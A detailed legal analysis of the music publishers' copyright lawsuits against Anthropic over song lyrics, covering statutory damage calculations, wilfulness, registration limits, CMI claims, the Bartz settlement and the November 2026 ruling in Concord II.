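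A judge can still reduce an extreme total. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a company had made about 1.85 million unlawful marketing calls, and damages of $500 per call came to $925 million. The Ninth Circuit held that such a total can violate the constitutional right to due process even if the sum for each call is lawful, and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether this one did. Anthropic would probably cite *Wakefield* against an award in the billions.

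### What makes infringement wilful

Section 504(c)(2) of the U.S. Code (2025) requires the copyright owner to prove wilfulness. In the Ninth Circuit, this means showing that the defendant knew it was infringing, or recklessly disregarded or deliberately ignored the owner's rights. Carelessness is not enough. In *Erickson Productions v. Kast* (2019), a jury had awarded a photographer's company $450,000 for three pictures, the maximum for wilful infringement. The Ninth Circuit set aside the finding of wilfulness because the trial judge had told jurors it was enough that the defendant should have known.

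A reasonable, good-faith belief in fair use can defeat a finding of wilfulness even if the defence fails. The Ninth Circuit said in *Evergreen Safety Council v. RSA Network* (2012) that a defendant with such a belief does not become a wilful infringer by continuing to use the work after the owner complains. In *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996), a federal appeals court in Ohio rejected a copy shop's fair use defence for student course packs but also threw out the finding of wilfulness because the law had been so unsettled.

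This helps Anthropic most on the training claims. After the rulings in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, it would be hard to call Anthropic reckless for believing that training on lyrics is fair use. If Judge Lee rules that such training is not fair use, $30,000 per song is a more realistic ceiling than $150,000.

The publishers have a better chance of proving that the torrenting was wilful. The internal messages show that Anthropic's staff knew the libraries were pirated, and Judge Alsup left wilfulness to the jury in Bartz. If Anthropic argues that its staff thought fair use covered the downloads, a jury would have to decide whether that belief was sincere and reasonable.

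The evidence about Claude's answers is mixed. Amodei's statement that models should not output copyrighted content suggests that he knew the law, but the guardrails suggest that the company was trying to obey it.

Even if the publishers prove wilfulness, the increase is discretionary. Jurors could find that Anthropic infringed wilfully and still award $750 per song.

### One award for each song

The publishers can recover only one award of statutory damages per song, however many infringements of it they prove. The congressional notes in CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes* explain that one infringer of one work owes a single amount "no matter how many acts of infringement are involved". If Anthropic torrented a song, scraped it from 50 websites, used it to train 16 models and supplied it to 1,000 users, the publishers could still recover only one award for that song in this suit.

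Amodei and Mann share liability only for torrenting, but the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Desire v. Manna Textiles* (2021) suggests that a song in both exhibits would still bring only one award. In that case, the court allowed one award for a whole group of infringers, in which a fabric company was jointly liable with each of the others. Anthropic would be in the fabric company's position.

### When the publishers registered their songs

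Statutory damages normally depend on registration. A note on section 412 in the U.S. Code (2011) calls them an "extraordinary" remedy for owners who have put their claims on the public record. If infringement of a published work began before registration, the owner can recover only actual damages and the infringer's profits, unless it registered the work within three months of publication.

The body of the complaint does not give the songs' registration dates. If a publisher released a song in 1995 but did not register it until 2023, it could not recover statutory damages for a LibGen download in June 2021. It might not recover them for later training either, because the Ninth Circuit held in *Derek Andrew v. Poof Apparel* (2008) that an owner cannot recover statutory damages for acts that continue an infringement that began before registration. The publishers would argue that each new model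 involves a new infringement.

Large music publishers routinely register their songs, so section 412 may disqualify few of them. It limits only awards under sections 504 and 505, so it does not apply to CMI damages.

### Whether a songbook counts as one work

Section 504(c) also provides that "all the parts of a compilation or derivative work constitute one work". The Association of Research Libraries (2008) gave the example of a magazine with 100 photographs. Infringing the magazine once can bring one award of up to $150,000, but without the rule the owner could claim up to $15 million.

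Anthropic could try to apply this rule to songbooks. Suppose a book contains 100 songs owned by 40 publishers, including twelve songs owned by Sony and Warner. If the book is one work, the maximum award for the whole book is $150,000, and it is unclear how the 40 owners would share it. If each song is a separate work, Sony and Warner alone could recover up to $1.8 million.

The Ninth Circuit's test, which is whether each part has independent economic value, favours the publishers. In a second *VHT v. Zillow* decision (2023), the court allowed separate awards for about 2,700 property photographs that VHT had registered together as a database, because each had its own value. The awards were only $200 or $800 each. Songs seem to pass this test easily, since publishers license them one at a time for recordings, lyric websites and sheet music.

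New York's federal appeals court takes a stricter approach. In *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010), it allowed only one award per album because the copyright owners had chosen to issue the songs as albums. But in *WB Music v. RTV Communication Group* (2006), where an unauthorised producer had put separately owned songs on CDs, it allowed an award for each song. A licensed songbook falls between the two cases because the music publishers allowed another company to assemble it.

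Anthropic's argument would be strongest for a book of songs that a single owner had issued only as a collection, and weakest for a hits anthology in which a songbook company had combined songs from unrelated owners. If Judge Lee accepted the argument for every book and Anthropic had torrented 500 songs in 100 books, the maximum damages for wilful infringement would fall from $75 million to $15 million.

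### How the total reaches billions

In the next table, every song counts as a separate, properly registered work. The publishers give no exact totals in the body of the complaint, so the round numbers are examples.

| Songs infringed | Minimum ($750) | Ordinary maximum ($30,000) | Wilful maximum ($150,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 torrented songs | $375,000 | $15 million | $75 million |
| 10,000 songs in Exhibit B | $7.5 million | $300 million | $1.5 billion |
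| 20,000 songs in Exhibit B | $15 million | $600 million | $3 billion |

The publishers' best evidence is of torrenting, but that claim is worth comparatively little. To reach $1 billion at the maximum of $150,000 per song, they would need to prove that Anthropic wilfully torrented 6,667 songs.

To recover billions in copyright damages, the publishers need the songs listed in Exhibit B, and therefore the claims about training and Claude's answers. The list also applies to the claims about scraping, datasets and scanning, but training is the act most likely to cover every song on it. The publishers would also need a finding of wilfulness, because without one damages are capped at $30,000 per song, or $600 million even for 20,000 songs.

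If training is fair use and the claims over acquiring the lyrics also fail, Anthropic would owe copyright damages only for Exhibit B songs that Claude unlawfully reproduced. The publishers cite six songs from Claude's answers to outside users. At the maximum of $150,000 per song for wilful infringement, damages for those six would total $900,000.

### Counting CMI violations

Damages for CMI violations could add a great deal, because section 1203 awards them for "each violation" and does not limit them to one award per work. The statute does not explain how to count violations, so there could be one for each song or one for each new copy from which Anthropic removed the information. Because the publishers allege that each model had a new training corpus, the table shows the totals if Anthropic removed a song's credits only once and if it removed them separately for each of the sixteen public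 models.

| Songs | One violation per song | Sixteen violations per song |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $25 million to $250 million | $400 million to $4 billion |
| 20,000 | $50 million to $500 million | $800 million to $8 billion |

Under the second method, even the minimum damages for 20,000 songs exceed the ordinary maximum for infringing their copyrights. The publishers would have to prove that Anthropic stripped the credits again for each model. It may instead have cleaned each page once and reused the stored result.

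Anthropic could argue that the court should count Anthropic's own acts, so that running a program over a large batch of pages is one violation, however many songs the pages contain. A federal judge in Pennsylvania took a related approach in *McClatchey v. Associated Press* (2007), a dispute over a news photograph. He held that the number of violations depended on the AP's own acts of distribution, not on how many subscribers received the picture. That reasoning would help Anthropic if the publishers tried to count each user who received an uncredited lyric as a separate violation, but it does not settle how many violations occur when one program strips credits from thousands of pages.

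### Songs claimed in more than one suit

In Concord II, Universal, Concord and ABKCO name "Eye of the Tiger" among the songs they say Anthropic torrented. Sony and Warner name it among the songs Anthropic allegedly "harvested", but don't say in that passage how Anthropic got it. Each group says it owns or controls its songs "in whole or in part", so both can have valid claims to the same song.

It is unclear whether Anthropic could owe two awards for a song at issue in both lawsuits. Section 504(c) allows one award for all infringements of a work "involved in the action". Concord II and the Sony and Warner suit are separate actions, so a literal reading would allow up to $300,000 for the song, even if Judge Lee consolidated the cases.

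The purpose of the rule suggests the opposite. In its report on the 1976 Copyright Act, a House of Representatives committee said that damages should multiply with the number of works, not with the number of owners or copyrights in a work. Two publishers that joined the same suit over one song would share one award, and it would be odd if they could double it by suing separately.

Judge Lee can avoid that result. Section 501(b) lets her require that other owners be notified or join the case, and she could divide a single award according to their shares. The publishers might justify separate awards if the suits covered different infringements, such as the training of different models. But both suits allege the same LibGen and PiLiMi downloads, and a second full award for those would be hard to defend.

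Because of the overlap, adding up the sums sought in the music cases also overstates Anthropic's potential liability. Comparing the song lists in the exhibits would show by how much.

### What Anthropic agreed to pay in Bartz

The Bartz settlement is the most useful comparison for the torrenting claim. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case after Judge Alsup retired, approved it on 20 July 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the settlement at $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,000 each. That is four times the ordinary statutory minimum per work and 2% of the maximum for wilful infringement, which would have been about $72 billion in total.

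Anthropic had downloaded at least seven million copies of books, but far fewer works qualified for payment. Each book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number, and its owner had to have registered its copyright within five years of publication. The registration also had to come before the download or within three months of publication, a condition that closely follows section 412.

At $3,000 per song, 500 torrented songs would cost Anthropic $1.5 million and 20,000 songs would cost $60 million. Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025) predicted that plaintiffs in other AI cases would use the $3,000 figure as a starting point for negotiations. The figure is a reasonable guide to the price of a torrented work but a poorer guide to the value of the training claims, because Judge Alsup had already ruled for Anthropic on training when the parties settled. Sony and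 Warner will also argue that a famous song is worth more than the average book in that settlement.

The settlement released the class's past claims over pirating, copying and training, but only for the listed works. Class members kept any claims about Claude's answers and about Anthropic's conduct on or after 25 August 2025. The class consists of people who own the right to reproduce a listed book, so a music publisher that owns a song in a songbook, but not the book itself, probably did not give up its claim.

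By April 2026, rightsholders had claimed 440,490 of the works, or 91.3%, while valid opt-outs covered 1,802. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that the class's lawyers asked for 12.5% of the fund and the judge awarded them 6.8%, about $101.6 million. It also quotes the author Courtney Milan's estimate that about $3,127 per claimed work would remain after fees and expenses. That is slightly more than the original average because rightsholders who filed claims share the money left by those who didn't. An author and a publisher with a current contract normally split the payment equally.

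Anthropic is paying the settlement in four instalments. The first was $300 million in October 2025, according to Silicon Canals. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) cites a September status report in which the class's lawyers said Anthropic paid $450 million on 19 August 2026. It owed another $450 million by 25 September 2027, or within 30 days of a "qualifying funding event" if that came sooner.

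Appeals could delay payments to authors and publishers because, under the agreement, the settlement cannot take effect until any appeals are over. The administrator then has 28 days to send out payments. Two groups of lawyers filed notices of appeal in August 2026 over their exclusion from the fee award. A class member filed another on 31 August, objecting to the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books, among other things. Writer Beware reported on 2 September that the court had told her to refile because the notice was not in the proper form.

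### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warns investors about copyright in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October to offer shares to the public. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (2026) quotes the company as saying that how copyright law applies to AI training "has not been authoritatively resolved" by courts in the United States or elsewhere. Anthropic states a good-faith belief that fair use protects it but acknowledges that it could be liable.

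Companies selling shares have to disclose significant risks, including lawsuits they expect to win, so the warning is not an admission that Anthropic infringed anyone's copyright.

Anthropic would need to show good faith to defeat wilfulness, but its statement of good faith is weak evidence. Anthropic wrote it in October 2026, while defending several copyright suits, and a jury deciding about torrenting would need to know what Amodei and Mann believed in 2021 and 2022. Messages from those years would be much better evidence. The statement is more persuasive about training, because by October 2026 Anthropic had won a ruling that supported it.

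## Anthropic's response and the ruling on a near-identical complaint

Anthropic's public response to Sony and Warner is brief and addresses only part of their case. The company has argued at more length against Universal, Concord and ABKCO, whose second lawsuit, Concord II, makes almost the same claims. On 4 November 2026 a judge dismissed claims in Concord II but let the companies try again. That ruling is the closest guide so far to how the Sony and Warner complaint might fare.

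### Anthropic's public statement

Hong quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the suit, the third from the same lawyers, is "recycling allegations from cases already before the courts". Anthropic also says that training generative AI models is "a transformative fair use", as the court held in Bartz, and that it will defend itself "robustly".

Anthropic is right about the lawyers, and much of the evidence comes from earlier cases. But Sony and Warner are not parties to those cases, so no other court is deciding what Anthropic owes them. Sharing a lawyer with an earlier plaintiff has little legal effect. In *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008), a man sued for aircraft records after his friend had sued for them and lost, and he hired the friend's lawyer. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough to bind him to the friend's defeat. Sony and Warner have a stronger position because they are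 suing over their own rights and the earlier music publishers have not lost.

Anthropic's description of Bartz is accurate but incomplete. Judge Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California did not decide whether all training of generative AI is fair use, and in the same order he refused to excuse Anthropic's pirated library.

Bartz therefore supports Anthropic on two of the seven acts that Sony and Warner list under Count III: training, and scanning books it had bought. It hurts Anthropic on the torrenting claims in Counts I and II. It does not directly address Count IV, because the Bartz plaintiffs made no claim about copyright management information.

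Anthropic has promised a robust defence but could still settle, as it did with the Bartz authors after fighting them for about a year.

### The Sony and Warner case since August

The defendants have to respond formally, with an answer or a motion to dismiss; a press statement has no effect on the case. It is unclear from the reports discussed here whether, by early December 2026, the defendants had responded, the court had formally assigned Judge Lee, related the case to the Concord suits or paused it, or the publishers had amended their complaint.

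Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a plaintiff normally has 90 days to deliver the complaint to the defendants, who then have 21 days to respond. For a complaint filed on 28 August, the response could be due between 18 September and 17 December. A defendant who agrees to waive formal delivery instead has 60 days from the date of the waiver request, and the two sides can agree to extend the deadline further.

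Anthropic might also ask for a stay until Judge Lee decides in Concord I whether training was fair use. The Supreme Court held in *Landis v. North American Company* (1936) that a judge may pause one case to wait for another. But if the delay could harm the other side, the party asking for it must show a clear case of hardship. Sony and Warner allege that Anthropic is still infringing their songs, so they could object that every month of delay adds to the harm.

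### What Anthropic challenged in Concord II

In its August motion in Concord II, Anthropic asked Judge Lee to dismiss two claims, one over lyrics in Claude's answers and the other over CMI.

Anthropic argued that the complaint "lacks even a single example of any allegedly infringing output", according to Music Business Worldwide. PayAuthors explains that this meant the complaint gave no example of Claude reproducing any of the 20,517 songs at issue. Universal, Concord and ABKCO had alleged that Claude "has generated and continues to generate" their lyrics, but had not identified an answer that contained them.

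Anthropic called the omission "particularly notable" because the companies had acknowledged that it had "refined and expanded" its guardrails, according to MLex's *Anthropic says music publishers still can't show copyright infringement in US case* (2026). It wanted the judge to dismiss the claim with prejudice because the companies had already had years, and several amended complaints, to produce an example.

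In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), one of the cases Anthropic cited, authors argued that everything ChatGPT wrote was an infringing derivative of the books used to train it. A judge in the same district dismissed that part of the case because the authors had not pointed to any answer that resembled their books.

Plaintiffs can often excuse a complaint that lacks detail by saying that the defendant holds the evidence. That is partly true here, since only Anthropic has the full record of what users asked and received. But anyone can ask Claude for a lyric and save the answer, so if the newer models still recite songs, Universal, Concord and ABKCO should be able to supply an example without much trouble. If they cannot, it is harder to believe that Claude still does this routinely.

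Anthropic's main argument on CMI was new. It said section 1202 applies only when CMI is removed from a complete copyrighted work, here a whole musical composition, and that the companies had never alleged that Anthropic possessed their complete compositions. A lyric page contains a song's words without its music, so on this view removing its credits would not violate the law.

That argument has two problems. First, the companies allege that Anthropic torrented sheet music, which normally contains both the music and the words. Second, the argument would oddly let a pirate avoid liability by leaving out the last verse before deleting the songwriter's name. Section 1202 refers to "copies" of a work, and a judge could reasonably treat a full set of lyrics as a copy of the song's words, which copyright protects as part of the composition.

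Anthropic did not ask the judge to dismiss the claims over torrenting or over training Claude, though it still disputes both. Its main defence to them is fair use, which usually depends on evidence. Amodei's separate motion challenged only the direct torrenting claim against him.

Universal, Concord and ABKCO replied on 31 August. They called Anthropic's arguments "thin challenges" that misstated the law and ignored the publishers' "extensive" allegations, according to Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive*.

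### The ruling of 4 November

The court had set both motions for a hearing before Judge Lee on 4 November. Law360 reports that on that day a California federal judge dismissed music publishers' claims against Anthropic and Amodei over more than 20,000 songs, but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint. Its public summary does not identify the claims or give the judge's reasons, so the motions are the best evidence of which claims the judge dismissed.

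The torrenting claim against Anthropic, the training claim and the contributory claims against the two founders very probably survived, although Law360's headline, "Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now", could suggest that the whole case failed. Neither motion to dismiss challenged those claims, and a judge deciding such a motion normally considers only the claims it challenges.

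The judge almost certainly dismissed the direct torrenting claim against Amodei, since that was the only claim he had asked to have dismissed. The judge must also have dismissed one or both of the claims that Anthropic challenged. The figure of more than 20,000 songs fits the claims over Claude's answers and CMI better than the torrenting claim, which concerns 714 songs, but Law360 may have been describing the size of the whole lawsuit.

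If the judge dismissed the claim over Claude's answers, her permission to amend it was a partial defeat for Anthropic, because the company had asked her to end that claim for good. The permission also suggests that she thought more facts might fix the claim. But courts in the Ninth Circuit readily allow amendments, so it is little indication of whether she expects the next version to succeed. It is unclear whether Universal, Concord and ABKCO had filed a new complaint by early December.

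### How the Sony and Warner complaint compares

The ruling does not bind Judge Lee in a different case, but she would need a reason to treat the same allegations differently. The table compares the claims in Concord II with those of Sony and Warner.

| Claim in Concord II | Challenged in August? | Sony and Warner's version |
|---|---|---|
| Direct infringement by torrenting, against Anthropic | No | Count I: nearly the same |
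| Direct infringement by torrenting, against Mann | No, he filed an answer | Count I: nearly the same |
| Direct infringement by torrenting, against Amodei | Yes, by Amodei | Count I: shares the weakness |
| Contributory infringement by torrenting, against both founders | No | Count II: nearly the same |
| Training Claude on lyrics | No | Count III: covers more models |
| Lyrics in Claude's answers | Yes, by Anthropic | Count III: stronger, because it names songs |
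| Removal of CMI | Yes, by Anthropic | Count IV: shares most of the weaknesses |

Anthropic has given no sign that it thinks it can defeat the torrenting claim on the pleadings. It could raise the three-year time limit against Sony and Warner, who sued seven months after Universal, Concord and ABKCO did. Amodei has a stronger defense to Count I than the company does, but he would still face Count II.

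Anthropic did not challenge the training claim in Concord II or in its October motion against BMG, so Sony and Warner will probably reach discovery on it even if the rest of Count III fails.

Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music avoid the most obvious fault in Concord II's claims about Claude's answers. They name six songs that Claude allegedly reproduced for outside users, and they cite specific pages of two exhibits from Concord I. Their lead law firm also represents the plaintiffs in Concord II, so it had known of Anthropic's objection for more than three weeks when it filed the new complaint.

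Sony and Warner have a further advantage because their suit includes the early models that Concord II leaves out. They can use an answer from 2023 to support their claim over an old model, which would not help in Concord II. PayAuthors reports that Anthropic asked Judge Lee to dismiss BMG's similar claim only for newer models, so Anthropic seems to accept the distinction.

She could do the same with Sony and Warner's claim, because the publishers do not date their six examples or show anyone getting their lyrics past the current guardrails. Anthropic might ask the judge to look at the exhibits, since a court may consider documents that a complaint relies on. The Ninth Circuit warned in *Khoja v. Orexigen Therapeutics* (2018) against using such documents to settle disputed facts at this stage, but a date or a model's name on an exhibit might not be in dispute.

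Six examples could be enough to support a claim over thousands of songs, because a complaint does not have to list every infringement. They give less support to the claim over imitations and new lyrics, which Sony and Warner also include in Count III, because the complaint quotes none that Claude wrote. If Judge Lee insists on examples, she could let the claim over copied lyrics proceed and dismiss the rest of that count.

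The CMI claim is the most vulnerable to the November ruling. Sony and Warner give much the same account of Anthropic choosing software to strip web pages as the complaint in Concord II, so if Judge Lee found that account inadequate there, she would probably do so again.

The judge's earlier rulings are somewhat more encouraging for Sony and Warner. *Anthropic scores dismissal of secondary liability DMCA CMI claims of Concord Music* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reports that the first version of the CMI claim in Concord I failed because it lacked specific allegations that Anthropic had intentionally removed CMI from the publishers' songs. She let a revised version proceed. Sony and Warner name the software and quote messages about the choice, the sort of detail the first version lacked. But the Ninth Circuit's later decision in *Doe v. GitHub* could have led her to be stricter by November.

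Anthropic's argument about complete works would affect some of Sony and Warner's allegations more than others. They allege that Anthropic held whole compositions, in sheet music from pirate libraries, Books3 and scanned books. But their detailed account of how Anthropic removed credits concerns web pages, which contain only the lyrics. If Judge Lee accepted the argument, they would need to show that Anthropic also removed credits from sheet music, and they have not described any software that did so.

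Sony and Warner can still fix some of these faults. The federal rules let a plaintiff amend a complaint once, without the judge's permission, within 21 days of receiving a motion to dismiss. Before that deadline, they could test the current models, add dates to the six examples and read the November ruling.

The claim over Claude's answers would not raise the maximum copyright damages if the training claim covers the same songs. It would help Sony and Warner more in answering the fair use defence. If Anthropic can remove the claim, it can argue that their suit is much more like Bartz, though the publishers could still offer the answers as evidence about the training.
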